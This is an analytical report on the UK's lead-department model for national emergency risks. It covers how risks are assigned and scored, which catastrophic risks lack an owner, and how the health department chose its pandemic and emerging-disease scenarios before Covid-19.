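# Lead-department ownership of national risks, and the catastrophic risks it leaves without an owner

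## National risk registers and the ministries that own each risk

A national risk register is a government's published list of the most serious emergencies it may face, such as pandemics, floods, long power cuts and attacks on infrastructure. Officials usually score each entry by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Many governments also make one ministry responsible for each entry. The United Kingdom calls that ministry the Lead Government Department, or lead department. For example, the health department leads on pandemics in England, and the Treasury leads on disruption to financial services. It is simple to assign an emergency that resembles one ministry's everyday work, but harder to assign one that involves many ministries or falls outside the work of all of them.

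The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, published the current British register on 14 July 2026. *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is 223 pages long and is for professional emergency planners, including those in businesses and voluntary groups; households get separate advice. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. The register's common scales let planners compare a flood with a cyber attack and decide which to prepare for first. New Zealand's register covers 28 national risks. The DPMC, the department that serves the country's prime minister and cabinet, says the register also helps agencies see how risks interact across sectors and find the gaps between them.

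### The restricted assessment and the public register

The British register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document in which the government assesses the most serious risks to the country. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* of 2023 was the first edition based directly on that assessment. It had 89 risks, by the Cabinet Office's count. In 2023 the government gave national security and commercial confidentiality as examples of its reasons for leaving information out. The 2026 edition has 95 risks, and the government told Parliament that it summarises all but the most sensitive classified risks (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2026).

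A risk can therefore be in the restricted assessment before it appears in the public register, or without ever appearing there. A paper published by the UK Parliament described a cyber attack on the police as a new risk joining the restricted assessment but "not yet in the public version". The risk appeared in the public register in July 2026. A risk's absence from the register is therefore weak evidence that the government has ignored it, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it has. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), objected to this secrecy after its members had read a version of the assessment. They found that local emergency planners, voluntary groups and businesses struggled to get the information they needed. The government has published more since then.

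The register is also limited to acute risks, which are events with a beginning and an end that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks weaken the economy, security or way of life over many years. Official examples include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a companion document published in 2025, assesses them by a different method.

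### What officials write down and score

Each register entry has a reasonable worst case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the risk that officials write down, score and use for planning. Planners need this detail because "pandemic", for example, can mean anything from a mild influenza to a disease that kills a large share of the people it infects. In a methodology paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked the owner of each risk to specify this scenario, and required it to be a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines it as the worst plausible version after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes.

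That exclusion keeps plans proportionate, but it hinders the study of catastrophes, because the scenarios officials set aside as too unlikely are also the ones that would cause the most deaths.

The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), which follows a method similar to the register's, describes how officials draft a scenario first and then judge its likelihood and impact. Each score therefore applies to one written scenario and is a poor guide to milder or harsher versions. Whoever writes the scenario has a good deal of influence over the score and over what everyone else prepares for.

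The pandemic entry in the 2026 register describes an outbreak of an unknown pathogen, which the World Health Organization calls "disease X". In this scenario, up to half of the population falls ill, and health and social care services face much higher demand for several years. Officials put the likelihood of this happening within five years at between 5 and 25 percent, the second-highest of five bands. They use the same five-year period for accidents and other natural hazards, but two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The pandemic scores 5 for impact on a scale of 1 to 5. Impact scores are based mainly on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and international order.

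In the British system, "catastrophic" means a score of 5, which the guide describes in general terms as large numbers of casualties and deaths and high economic costs. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, reported that a cyber attack on a water company rates as "moderate", a 3, which corresponds to up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. A wider failure of water infrastructure, with the loss of drinking water, is a separate entry, which officials raised to catastrophic in 2026 after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services. A national power outage is also catastrophic, though much less likely than a pandemic. None of these scenarios need threaten the country's survival, so the official use of "catastrophic" is much milder than that of writers on human extinction.

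Scoring risks one at a time makes them comparable, but it also makes it easy to miss what happens when they combine. The Lords committee of 2021 concluded that the assessment failed to account for interconnected and cascading risks, and that it was biased against risks with low likelihood and high impact. In *Are we ready?* (2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee made a similar complaint that plans deal with a power cut or a cyber attack, but not with several emergencies that strike together or set one another off. The government does not accept that it overlooks such combinations. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, a written answer he gave as a Cabinet Office minister, said that policy makers "are encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at every update. Encouragement is weak, whereas the rule for chronic risks is firmer, at least on paper. The 2026 guide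 states that risk owners "must" produce evidence of how risks such as climate change and AI make acute emergencies worse.

### What it means to own a risk

Risk ownership rests on ministerial responsibility, the convention that a minister answers to parliament for a department. In the UK, a secretary of state heads each large department. The permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, answers to the secretary of state, who answers to Parliament. Each department has its own staff and a budget that Parliament approves, and statutes give its minister legal powers. The health secretary can spend the health budget on vaccines and must defend that choice to Parliament, but does not run the schools or the electricity grid. Making a department the owner of a risk gives its minister both the means to act on that risk and a duty to explain how it is handled.

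*The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (UK Government, 2023) divides a lead department's work on a risk into six stages. The department watches for new and changing risks in its area (anticipation) and works out the scenarios, with their likelihood and impact (assessment). It tries to stop the event or make it less severe (prevention and mitigation), and it writes plans and tests them in exercises (preparation). In an emergency, it leads or coordinates central government's part in dealing with the immediate effects (response) and then in repairing the damage (recovery).

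These jobs can be split between departments, so a risk may have one owner for assessment and another for recovery. For floods in England, the environment department leads every stage up to and including the response, and the ministry for housing and local government then leads the recovery. For volcanic ash that grounds aircraft, the Met Office, the national weather service, identifies the risk, while the transport department assesses and prepares for it. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the devolved governments lead on many of the same emergencies.

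A department can also assess a risk well but prepare for it badly. It may write a careful pandemic scenario, for example, without anyone buying the protective equipment the scenario implies. Finding such gaps requires assurance, in which someone other than the plan's author checks that the department's preparations exist and would work. The Lords committee of 2021 wanted independent checks of this kind every year.

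Under the 2023 guidance, a lead department does not take "sole responsibility" for its risk. It has to identify the other departments that the emergency would involve, settle who does what, and coordinate the work. The lead has money, staff and powers for its own share of the work, but coordinating the rest is harder because ministerial responsibility gives it no command over another minister's resources.

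The centre, meaning the offices that serve the head of government and the cabinet, coordinates across departments. In the UK this is chiefly the Cabinet Office. According to the UK Government's *The Little Amber Book executive summary*, it designates the lead departments and, in the most serious crises, coordinates the response itself through COBR, the government's central crisis machinery. If it is unclear who should lead in an emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on the choice and coordinates the response until there is a lead.

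### How a risk comes to have no owner

A cross-cutting risk has causes, effects or remedies that fall within the responsibilities of several departments. It need not be catastrophic. The 2023 guidance, for example, divides industrial action among eight departments according to who is on strike, from postal workers to prison staff. The most extreme cross-cutting risks are whole-system emergencies, which affect most of government and society at once; a severe pandemic is the usual example. An emergency of that size will involve many departments, but it still has an owner if one of them, or the centre of government, is accountable for all of it.

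A risk is orphaned if no department is responsible for the whole of it, whether or not it is on the register. The term is unofficial. A risk can be orphaned in three ways, which call for different remedies.

A risk may not be on the public register at all. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the 2025 edition already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the July 2026 edition describes AI as something that makes other emergencies worse, especially cyber attacks, and mentions no loss-of-control scenario among the new entries. Such a risk has no public scenario or score. It may still have an owner in some sense, because departments are supposed to look for new risks in their areas that are not on the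 register, and it may be in the restricted assessment. But people outside government would find it hard to hold a minister to account for it.

A risk can also be on the register and have a lead department whose responsibilities cover only part of it. In reporting on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government described how departments would divide the work in a national power outage. The energy department would work with the electricity system operator to restore supply as fast as possible. Every other department would deal with the effects on its own sector, such as hospitals or schools, and the Cabinet Office would help to coordinate. This is a sensible way to restore power, but preparing for several days without electricity also depends on the other departments having plans that fit together, and the energy department is badly placed to ensure that. Covid-19 exposed the same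 weakness in a risk that had been on the register for years with the health department as its lead.

A risk can also be divided among several departments, with none responsible for the whole. Severe space weather, in which eruptions on the sun disturb satellites and power grids, comes close to this. The Lords committee of 2021 warned that it could disable satellite navigation, the internet and power supplies for weeks or longer. Under the 2023 guidance, the Met Office identifies and assesses the risk, while the technology department handles preparation, response and recovery for satellite services, the transport department for aviation and the energy department for the grid. For ordinary severe storms, the guidance has the Cabinet Office coordinate from the outset where it expects cross-cutting effects, but the entry for space weather has no such provision. Although the Cabinet Office could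 still step in under its general duties and the three departments may cooperate closely, no single minister has to answer under the guidance for whether the country as a whole is ready.

Such gaps can exist, but it is harder to establish how common they are and how much harm they do. Inquiries and official papers record what departments did far better than why they did it, and a gap that looks like avoidance may be an oversight or a reasonable judgement about priorities. Several questions follow. How does a government choose the lead for each risk, and why has it kept the model despite criticism? Why does a department put forward one risk or scenario and leave out another? Why do risks that cross departments go without an owner even when officials know about them, and what harm did that do when Covid-19 came? Which catastrophic risks fall outside every ministry's responsibilities? How far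 can the centre of government make departments prepare? Have other countries found a better arrangement? Who could take on the risks that nobody now owns?

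## How a risk is assigned to a lead department, and why

The Cabinet Office decides which department leads on a risk. It usually chooses the one that already makes policy in the area and has the relevant expertise, so responsibility for emergencies mostly follows the way ministers have divided everyday work among departments.

The UK Government's list of lead departments gives the results. It dates from August 2023 and was still on the government's website in late November 2026. It covers 46 types of emergency, from drought to disruption of the armed forces. Officials left out a few others for national security reasons. They made the types broader than the register's entries because departments must also look out for risks not yet on the register. This breadth has helped keep the list usable. When a cyber attack on the police was added to the public register in July 2026, the Home Office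 was already the lead for disruption to policing in England, including by cyber attack.

### What the lead does, and what other departments owe it

The list groups the six stages of a lead department's work into three columns. The first names the lead for identification and assessment, the second for prevention, preparation and response, and the third for recovery. In most entries, the same department appears in all three. One advantage of grouping preparation with response is that the department that writes a plan also has to carry it out.

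A lead department does much of its work through its agencies, local emergency services and the private companies that run most infrastructure. Some lead departments, or the bodies under them, also regulate those companies. The list asserts that owning a risk will not conflict with a regulator's other duties or reduce its independence, but it does not explain how departments should prevent either.

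Local services handle most emergencies without help from London. When central government has to step in, the lead department's own crisis team can usually manage without COBR, according to the UK Government's short guide to crisis response. The most drastic step available is to make temporary law under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. *The Amber Book*, the UK Government's full crisis handbook, makes the lead department responsible for drafting these emergency regulations, working closely with the Cabinet Office. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers appear never to have used the powers in their present form, so nobody knows how well a department would draft the regulations under pressure.

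In a national power outage, each department deals with the effects on its own sector. The same division of work applies to every critical sector on the list. In return, the lead department must help the others where it controls something they need.

Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, told the National Resilience Committee on 9 July that departments sometimes assume a risk led by another department is no longer their concern, and neglect its knock-on effects (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He helped write the government's 2022 resilience framework, so he was not hostile to the model. He gave no examples, and the transcript is uncorrected, so neither he nor the committee's members had yet had the chance to amend it.

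If it is unclear which department should lead once an emergency has begun, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister. Before an emergency, the only rule is that the Cabinet Office designates the lead department. The list includes no procedure for when a department wants to refuse a risk or two departments both want it, and it does not explain how officials settled the awkward cases.

### Two entries from start to finish

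The Treasury leads on disruption of financial services at every stage and for the whole of the UK, which is about as simple as ownership gets. It must watch for new threats to banks and payments, write the scenario, and judge its likelihood and impact. It must then make the disruption less likely or less severe, plan for it, test the plan, and lead the response and then the recovery. The same minister answers to Parliament at each stage.

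The Treasury also has unusually strong regulators to work with. Paddy McGuinness, deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018, told the National Resilience Committee that the CBEST programme tests banks' resilience to breaking point, so that everyone learns at what point a given bank would fail, and that such testing was not common in other industries. Even here the Treasury does not own everything. If payments stopped for a week, the department that pays pensions and benefits would still need its own plan for getting money to people.

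For flooding in England, by contrast, the lead passes from the environment department to the housing and local government ministry for the recovery. The list attributes such changes to the different skills that each phase requires. During a flood, the government needs people who understand rivers and flood defences, and afterwards it needs people who deal with damaged homes and with the councils that look after displaced families. The list splits responsibility for dam failures in the same way. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each lead on their own floods at every stage, and the governments concerned are supposed to work together when a flood crosses a border.

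This division is sensible, but it requires a handover that the Treasury's risk does not. The list defines response and recovery but does not set the point at which one becomes the other, so the two ministries have to agree on it. Also, one ministry leads on preventing floods and another on repairing the damage, so some of the benefit of better defences goes to the second ministry. The list cannot show whether this has ever affected decisions about flood defences.

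For other entries, the lead is shared or depends on the circumstances. The environment department leads on poor air quality unless the response is mainly for the health service, in which case the health department leads. Two departments lead jointly on terrorist attacks on transport. The health department leads on an infectious disease in England if it spreads naturally or escapes from a laboratory by accident. If someone releases a pathogen deliberately, the Home Office generally leads on the response and the environment department on the recovery. If nobody knows at first which of these has happened, the rule for unclear leads matters a great deal.

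The list is least specific about recovery. For civil unrest and for emergencies at major events in England, it names no recovery lead in advance because the choice depends on what happened. After most domestic terrorist attacks in England, the Home Office gives specialist support to victims, and the government chooses any other leads at the time.

### How the model has lasted

In evidence to the National Resilience Committee on 16 July (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026), Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, traced today's emergency powers to a 1920 Act that made the regulations of the First World War permanent. He said that planners treated attack as the defining problem after the Second World War, and that towards the end of the Cold War they moved to an "all-hazards" approach, in which war is one risk among many. That shift made it more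 natural to divide risks among departments, since different ministries routinely deal with floods, epidemics and power cuts.

The Cabinet Office's public web page on lead departments, *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), dates from January 2011. Dissatisfaction with the lead-department model is at least as old. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, told the National Resilience Committee that she had devised the National Security Council partly because of the lead department's failings in decision-making. The government set up the council, a committee of senior ministers chaired by the prime minister, in 2010.

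In her experience before 2010, departments would reach an agreement in the Cabinet Office, and then the lead department's minister would do something quite different on the day, usually at the expense of the other departments. She called this "a fairly frequent event". Her remedy was to bring every interested department into the main decisions early, which changed how ministers discussed a problem but left the lead department in place.

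The government also kept the model after Covid-19. In its 2022 resilience framework (extract published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), it promised to clarify responsibilities but still based them on lead departments. The 2023 list followed from that promise. The inquiry later called on the government to abolish the model for whole-system emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge of them. According to Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*, ministers agreed to give the Cabinet Office a larger role in such emergencies, but alongside the lead department, not in place of it. In its 2025 resilience action plan, the UK Government still said it planned through a lead department for every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment.

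### The Expectations Set of November 2026

Until recently, the list of lead departments was clearer about who was responsible for each risk than about what good work would look like. The government set out to fix this after the inquiry's first report. It first planned separate guidance on catastrophic risks, then folded that work into a general statement of what it expects from lead departments, which it said would appear by the end of 2025. It missed that deadline, and the UK Government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) gives a new date of October to December 2026.

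The Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set*, published on 26 November 2026, is organised around the "resilience cycle", the government's name for the stages from anticipating a risk to recovering from it. A department reads the parts that cover the stages it leads.

The document also sets out what other departments should do to support the lead, on the principle that each is responsible for effects within its own sector or policy area. The 2023 list already included that principle in a note above the entries on critical sectors. This guidance on supporting roles is useful because the departments that de Minckwitz complained about can now look up what others expect of them. The document also describes the Cabinet Office's role, including its leadership in catastrophic emergencies that affect the whole system.

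The Cabinet Office intends departments to assess themselves against the set, which it calls a consistent and evidence-led basis for assessment. A common standard should at least make the results comparable across risks, so that weak plans stand out. But the set is guidance, and departments may assess themselves generously, so outside assurance matters too. Days after the guidance was published, there was no evidence on whether it had improved any department's preparations.

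On the same day, the Cabinet Office withdrew its older guidance on the lead department's role and best practice but left the 2023 list in place. The new expectations for departments are therefore attached to a three-year-old list of leads, which still uses the housing ministry's former name.

### The case for leaving risks with departments

Five witnesses discussed the model in the National Resilience Committee's two July sessions, and all of them would keep it in some form. Dame Angela Eagle, who had been security minister for only a month, and Hargreaves, who operates the system day to day, had an obvious interest in keeping it. The other three had left government and were freer to criticise it.

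Departments hold the statutory powers and oversee the arm's-length bodies, such as regulators and agencies, that do much of the practical work. McGuinness's first argument was that the government therefore has to work through departments unless it moves all those powers to someone else. This is hard to dispute, because a central emergency agency that took charge of a water shortage would still need the environment department to use its powers over water, unless Parliament gave the agency powers of its own.

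But the argument from statutory powers shows only that departments must take part, not that one of them should lead the others. In an emergency that needs the powers of six ministries, the argument applies equally to all six, and it is compatible with a central body that directs them.

McGuinness also feared that a government that concentrated its crisis work in one place could deal with only one problem at a time. A prime minister usually faces several at once, and a distributed system lets the environment department handle one while other ministries handle the rest. Eagle described something similar from her previous job as an environment minister. During the supply problems that followed the war in the Middle East, she met people from the farm supply industry, who told her what was happening to fertiliser prices and what they might run short of. Other departments examined their own sectors,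 and COBR collected the findings.

This example supports McGuinness's view that it is useful to have many departments at work, although it also depended on a centre to combine the results. He gave no case of a central agency being overwhelmed as he feared. A large agency with several teams might cope with several crises, but it would cost money. De Minckwitz thought that Britain had neither the funds nor the administrative capacity to build an equivalent of FEMA, the US federal emergency agency. Those limits are a reason not to change now, but they do not show that the present arrangement is better.

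McGuinness also argued that every department would need to be able to act in a major war, and that a system run from one place could not manage this. In peacetime the armed forces help civilian authorities, for example by pumping water off flooded land. In a major war the whole of civilian government would have to support the military, as it did in the Second World War.

Neville-Jones defended the lead-department model on the grounds that, under the British constitution, the money lies with the secretary of state who is accountable for it, and that this is difficult to change. A central body without a budget could ask for stockpiles or flood barriers but could not buy them. She had seen the model fail often enough to design a new institution around its weaknesses, and she still concluded that she had no better alternative. Because she was a critic, her support counts for more than praise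 from the people who run the system. But it is limited, since she was describing a constraint Britain has to live with and did not claim that it produces good preparation.

Eagle's main argument to the National Resilience Committee was that responsibility should lie with the people who know a sector best and have the widest contacts in it. A separate national emergency organisation would have to prepare for every kind of emergency without specialist knowledge of any sector. The fertiliser meetings illustrate this, since an official with no experience of farming might not have known whom to invite.

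Hargreaves also said that resilience has to work "with the grain" of how the country generally runs, or staff will treat it as a separate task rather than as part of all their work. He made a similar argument about local resilience forums, where councils, emergency services and others plan for emergencies. If the government turned these forums into separate bodies with their own duties, he thought, the members would pass their responsibilities on to them. This is plausible, and he has watched many officials at work, but he offered no evidence that it had happened. The present model already has a similar problem if de Minckwitz is right that departments stop worrying about a risk once another department owns it.

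Eagle had assured the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that the government was not complacent. In November 2026 the committee reported that the government did appear to be complacent, and that its systems "must come out of their silos".

### Responding to risks and finding them

Most of these arguments are about acting on risks rather than identifying them. A minister needs statutory powers to close a port or order a company to restore supplies, but an official rarely needs them to identify and record a risk. The fear that a centre can do only one thing at once applies to emergencies, which come without warning and may overlap. Risk assessment is slower, so one team can work through many risks in turn. Wartime support for the military is also a matter of action. Control of the budget matters for prevention and preparation, which need funding, but it does not make a department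 better at spotting risks.

The argument from knowledge also applies to finding risks. Eagle made this connection herself, saying that people with sector knowledge were the best people "to be thinking about emergencies and risk". She noted that food producers depend on carbon dioxide, including for slaughtering livestock, and that a shortage of basic chemicals can disrupt whole supply chains. The environment department is more likely to hear of such a weakness than a small team in the Cabinet Office. Her argument is strongest for dangers that arise within an existing sector whose companies and experts already talk to a department. It is much weaker for a danger that no industry has yet experienced, or one that becomes serious only when several sectors fail together.

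The official list only partly follows her argument. For volcanic ash, severe storms and space weather, the Met Office has the scientific expertise and identifies the risk, although other departments hold the powers and would lead most of the response. The government could divide the work this way for other risks without abandoning lead departments.

Neville-Jones recalled another warning from outside the ministries. She said the security service, MI5, told the prime minister that terrorism in Britain was likely to increase, and nothing happened, partly because the government had no easy machinery for dealing with it. This is one person's recollection, and she gave no date.

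Hargreaves's point about incentives gives some support to having departments identify risks, because their staff might stop looking if a central team took over the whole search. The government could avoid this by leaving the duty with departments and having another body search as well. The case for a single lead is much stronger in an emergency, when two bodies trying to command the response can do real damage, than in the search for risks, where duplication wastes some staff time.

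In an update on its resilience framework, the UK Government (2023) defended the lead-department model, claiming that it gives responsibilities to those best placed to carry them out and ensures that "all known risks" are fully owned and managed. Even if that were true of every risk on the list, it would cover only risks already identified, and departments do most of the identifying.

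## How departments choose the risks and scenarios they put forward

Departments look for and assess risks in their own areas, so they are involved in almost every step of adding a risk to the national assessment. The Cabinet Office sets the rules, chairs the discussions and questions the results, and ministers approve the finished document.

The procedure is best documented for 2016 and 2019. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published part of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's instructions to departments for 2016, and an Inquiry extract covers those for 2019. Until 2019, the UK's National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies over five years, and its National Security Risk Assessment covered wider threats over 20 years. The Secretariat merged them that year into a single assessment of about 130 risks.

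### From a department's own list to the national one

The search for risks begins inside departments. Every two years the Secretariat asked risk owners to update their existing scenarios and consider whether new evidence called for more. According to the 2019 instructions, the national assessment is what remains after officials filter the departments' own, much longer risk registers. A danger outside every department's policy area can be left out without anyone having judged it, because it is on no department's register.

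A department or agency that wanted to add a risk had to make a written case, with references to original sources. The instructions for both years mention no other proposers, so a university researcher or local emergency planner who noticed a risk would have needed to persuade a department to propose it. A department with no responsibility for the subject had little reason to spend staff time on it. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials also consulted academics and industry when they identified risks. Outsiders can now contribute earlier, but a department or another public body must still own and assess the risk.

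The proposal then had to meet the entry criteria. In 2016 an accident or natural hazard needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. In 2019 the threshold became 1 in 100,000 within the next year. The two thresholds are almost the same, since a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 adds up to about 1 in 20,000 over five years. (The 2019 threshold also appears in the instructions as 0.00001 percent, which is a hundred times too small and presumably a slip.) For an attack, officials needed credible evidence that someone had both the intent and the capability to carry it out. The emergency also had to be serious enough to challenge central government, and officials tried to avoid several entries with very similar consequences.

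The likelihood threshold is low enough to admit some very rare disasters, but for a new kind of danger, the evidence requirement is harder to meet. The Secretariat could set a risk aside as "under review" if officials knew too little to assess it, and someone then has to pay for the missing research. The lead departments for floods and animal diseases fund such research as part of their ordinary work. A risk without an owner may stay under review because no department is responsible for funding the research.

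The Secretariat chaired a cross-government steering group that discussed new proposals. Its members included the departments that owned risks, other departments that an emergency might affect, the bodies that assess terrorist and cyber threats, and the devolved governments. The group asked whether a scenario had consequences that no other entry covered, and whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences. It also considered where the scenario would fall on the matrix of likelihood and impact, and how adding it would affect contingency planning.

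This last consideration means that the burden of preparing for a risk can affect whether it gets onto the list. That isn't necessarily improper, because the assessment is a planning tool and the Secretariat openly called it "pragmatically selective". But a proposal that no department supported would have had nobody to defend it in the discussions, except perhaps the Secretariat.

Once the group had agreed the list, each owner wrote its reasonable worst case scenarios. The Secretariat encouraged owners to consult scientists, companies, intelligence agencies and other departments. The 2021 Lords committee, drawing on evidence from Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, called the choice of scenario a subjective judgement. Even if a risk with no owner had reached this stage, it would have gone no further, because nobody would have been responsible for writing its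 scenario, and officials cannot score a risk without one.

To score the risks, the Secretariat sent each owner a spreadsheet to fill in with the expected deaths, injuries, evacuations, economic costs and lost services. It converted these into scores, and could challenge any figures that looked wrong. Owners had less control over the scores for attacks. Under the 2016 instructions, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the scores for terrorists' intent and capability, and an agency that protects infrastructure usually agreed the score for the country's vulnerability. Departments therefore have most influence over the scores for accidents and natural hazards, including disease.

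Independent expert groups reviewed the most cross-cutting risks. In 2016 the Secretariat passed their recommendations to each risk's owner, who could reject them but had to give "a clear rationale". Each department's chief scientific adviser checked its completed forms. The government's chief scientific adviser and committees of officials and ministers then approved the whole assessment. Any of these people could have questioned a weak scenario, but with some 130 entries in the assessment, they would have struggled to notice that a risk was missing.

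The UK Government's 2026 guide describes broader panels, with members from industry, charities, universities and local areas, and cites avoiding groupthink as a reason for the mix. Its description of the method does not explain who decides when a panel and a risk owner disagree.

An official who scores a risk in the spreadsheet helps decide how much work their own department will have to do. In 2019 the highest-rated risks were likely to need their own plans, while planners could deal with many others through general preparations for common consequences, such as mass casualties.

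### What a department stands to gain or lose

A department that lists a risk takes on the work of addressing it, but may not get the money to do so. *Module 1*, the first report of the Covid-19 inquiry (Hallett, 2024), describes how Northern Ireland's health department recorded in its 2018–19 risk register that health and social care might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. The department then did too little about the problem, and the inquiry was told that this was because of a lack of resources. Listing the risk had not brought in enough money, and the inquiry could later quote the entry. An official who saw this might be more guarded the next time, though there is no evidence that anyone was.

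The Lords committee found that government has a "traditional disincentive" to invest against possible risks, especially unlikely ones with severe effects, and that fear of criticism can make officials more secretive than they need to be. Neither finding is about nominating risks, but officials who keep an assessment secret for fear of criticism may also hesitate to list a danger they have not prepared for.

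The burden may not be heavy. The committee also noted that the Secretariat had no power to formally audit a department's preparations, which makes the duty to prepare easier to accept. A risk's place near the top of the national list may also help its department get money from the Treasury. A self-interested department might therefore want a risk on the list or off it, depending on which effect it expected to be stronger.

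Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that officials act partly in their own interest, defend their organisation's territory, and pass good news about themselves upwards more readily than bad. A department that behaved this way would propose risks central to its remit and neglect dangers at the edges. It would also object if another department tried to write its central risks, and describe its own readiness generously.

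The Welsh Government's risk register may be an example of generous scoring. Its scores before the pandemic implied that Wales had become better able to cope with one. Andrew Goodall, the Welsh Government's permanent secretary, told the inquiry that with hindsight officials should have scored the risk higher.

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, describes governments as collections of large organisations that act through established routines. These organisations deal with uncertainty by preparing for a few standard scenarios, which they tend to keep after circumstances have changed. On this account, officials write the scenario that their existing plans, stockpiles and specialists can handle because they have learned to see the problem that way, not necessarily because they are protecting their own interests. Allison also described policy as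 the outcome of bargaining among officials whose views reflect their posts. If so, a scenario should show signs of negotiation among the departments that would have to act on it.

Some economists, most famously William Niskanen, thought that officials try to enlarge their budgets. If so, departments will put forward as many large and frightening scenarios as the Treasury will find credible. Patrick Dunleavy argued instead, in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), that senior officials gain little from most of the money that passes through a department. They care more about interesting, prestigious work close to ministers, so they hand routine operations to agencies. If he is right, senior officials will be happy to write scenarios and brief ministers on them, but less keen to run warehouses, laboratories and contact-tracing teams.

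Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) starts from the premise that voters and the press tend to punish failures more than they reward successes. Politicians and officials therefore protect themselves by presenting events favourably, passing responsibility to others, and choosing procedures that are hard to criticise, such as following a protocol or staying with the majority. Hood's argument suggests that a department will avoid an optional duty that could go badly wrong, and that if it can't, it will base its scenario on an expert committee's advice.

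Together, these theories can explain almost any result. A large scenario looks like a bid for money, a small one like an attempt to avoid work, and one that follows the department's expert committee like protection from blame, though following the committee may simply be sensible. How officials arrived at a scenario is therefore a better test of the theories than the scenario's size.

### Influenza and the coronavirus scenario

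From 2005 until just before Covid-19, officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the most serious emergency risk facing the UK. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, a senior official explained why in a briefing note. Three pandemics in the twentieth century implied a 3 percent chance of another in any year, and the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths.

The health department also owned a scenario for an emerging infectious disease other than influenza. Hallett compiled the figures for both scenarios from the restricted assessments. "Casualties" here means people who are harmed but survive.

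| Assessment | Pandemic influenza: deaths | Pandemic influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | Half the population | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

The 2017 public register put deaths from an emerging disease at up to about 100, below even the range in the restricted 2016 assessment. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

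In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the health department, judged that a new infection of this kind was likely, but said it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department based the small scenario on data from a single outbreak, SARS in 2002–03, in which a coronavirus killed about 800 people worldwide before health workers contained it. The scenario had roughly the same proportion of deaths to cases as SARS, about one in ten. Hallett called relying on SARS alone a significant error. This choice implied to planners that a new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

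The two scenarios also treated the government's response differently. The influenza scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures because officials thought it too hard to predict. The 2019 emerging disease scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Part of the gap between 820,000 deaths and 200 therefore came from an assumption about how well the government would respond, which the scores alone did not show.

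Expert consensus is the simplest explanation for the emphasis on influenza. Specialists throughout the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett accepts that it was and still is. Because the advice was so widespread, one British department's interests are unlikely to explain it.

Consensus explains the coronavirus figures less well. The expert committee had declined to estimate the impact of a new infection, but the department's scenario included an estimate anyway. Owners had to enter numbers for deaths and casualties, and the Secretariat wanted them to use data or historical precedent where they could. SARS was a well-studied outbreak that provided both, so an official could have arrived at 200 deaths without any ulterior motive.

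The health department was clearly not trying to avoid pandemics altogether, since it put forward one of the largest scenarios in the assessment and kept it there for years. A department that wanted a bigger budget might have done the same, but it would also have had reason to add a second kind of pandemic, with its own costs for testing, tracing and isolation. The health department did not add one. It also didn't need so many deaths to get a high score, because the top level for deaths begins just above 1,000 on the 2020 register's indicative scale, which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reproduces.

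Allison's account of routines fits better. Britain had plans for influenza and specialist units for rare, dangerous infections, and the assessment included one scenario suited to each. A coronavirus that spread as easily as influenza required things that neither set of preparations provided.

Officials seem to have believed that this gap was small. The Cabinet Office later said they had assumed that a plan for pandemic influenza would overlap considerably with one for other easily transmitted respiratory diseases. The Secretariat's 2016 instructions asked owners to describe a milder and a more severe version of every scenario, but Hallett found that this led to very little planning with multiple scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told her that several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that the Secretariat "did not realistically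 have the capacity". This is the nearest the evidence comes to a stated motive, and it concerns the workload at the centre of government, not the interests of the health department. Hammond was defending a system she had run, but a shortage of staff is a plausible reason.

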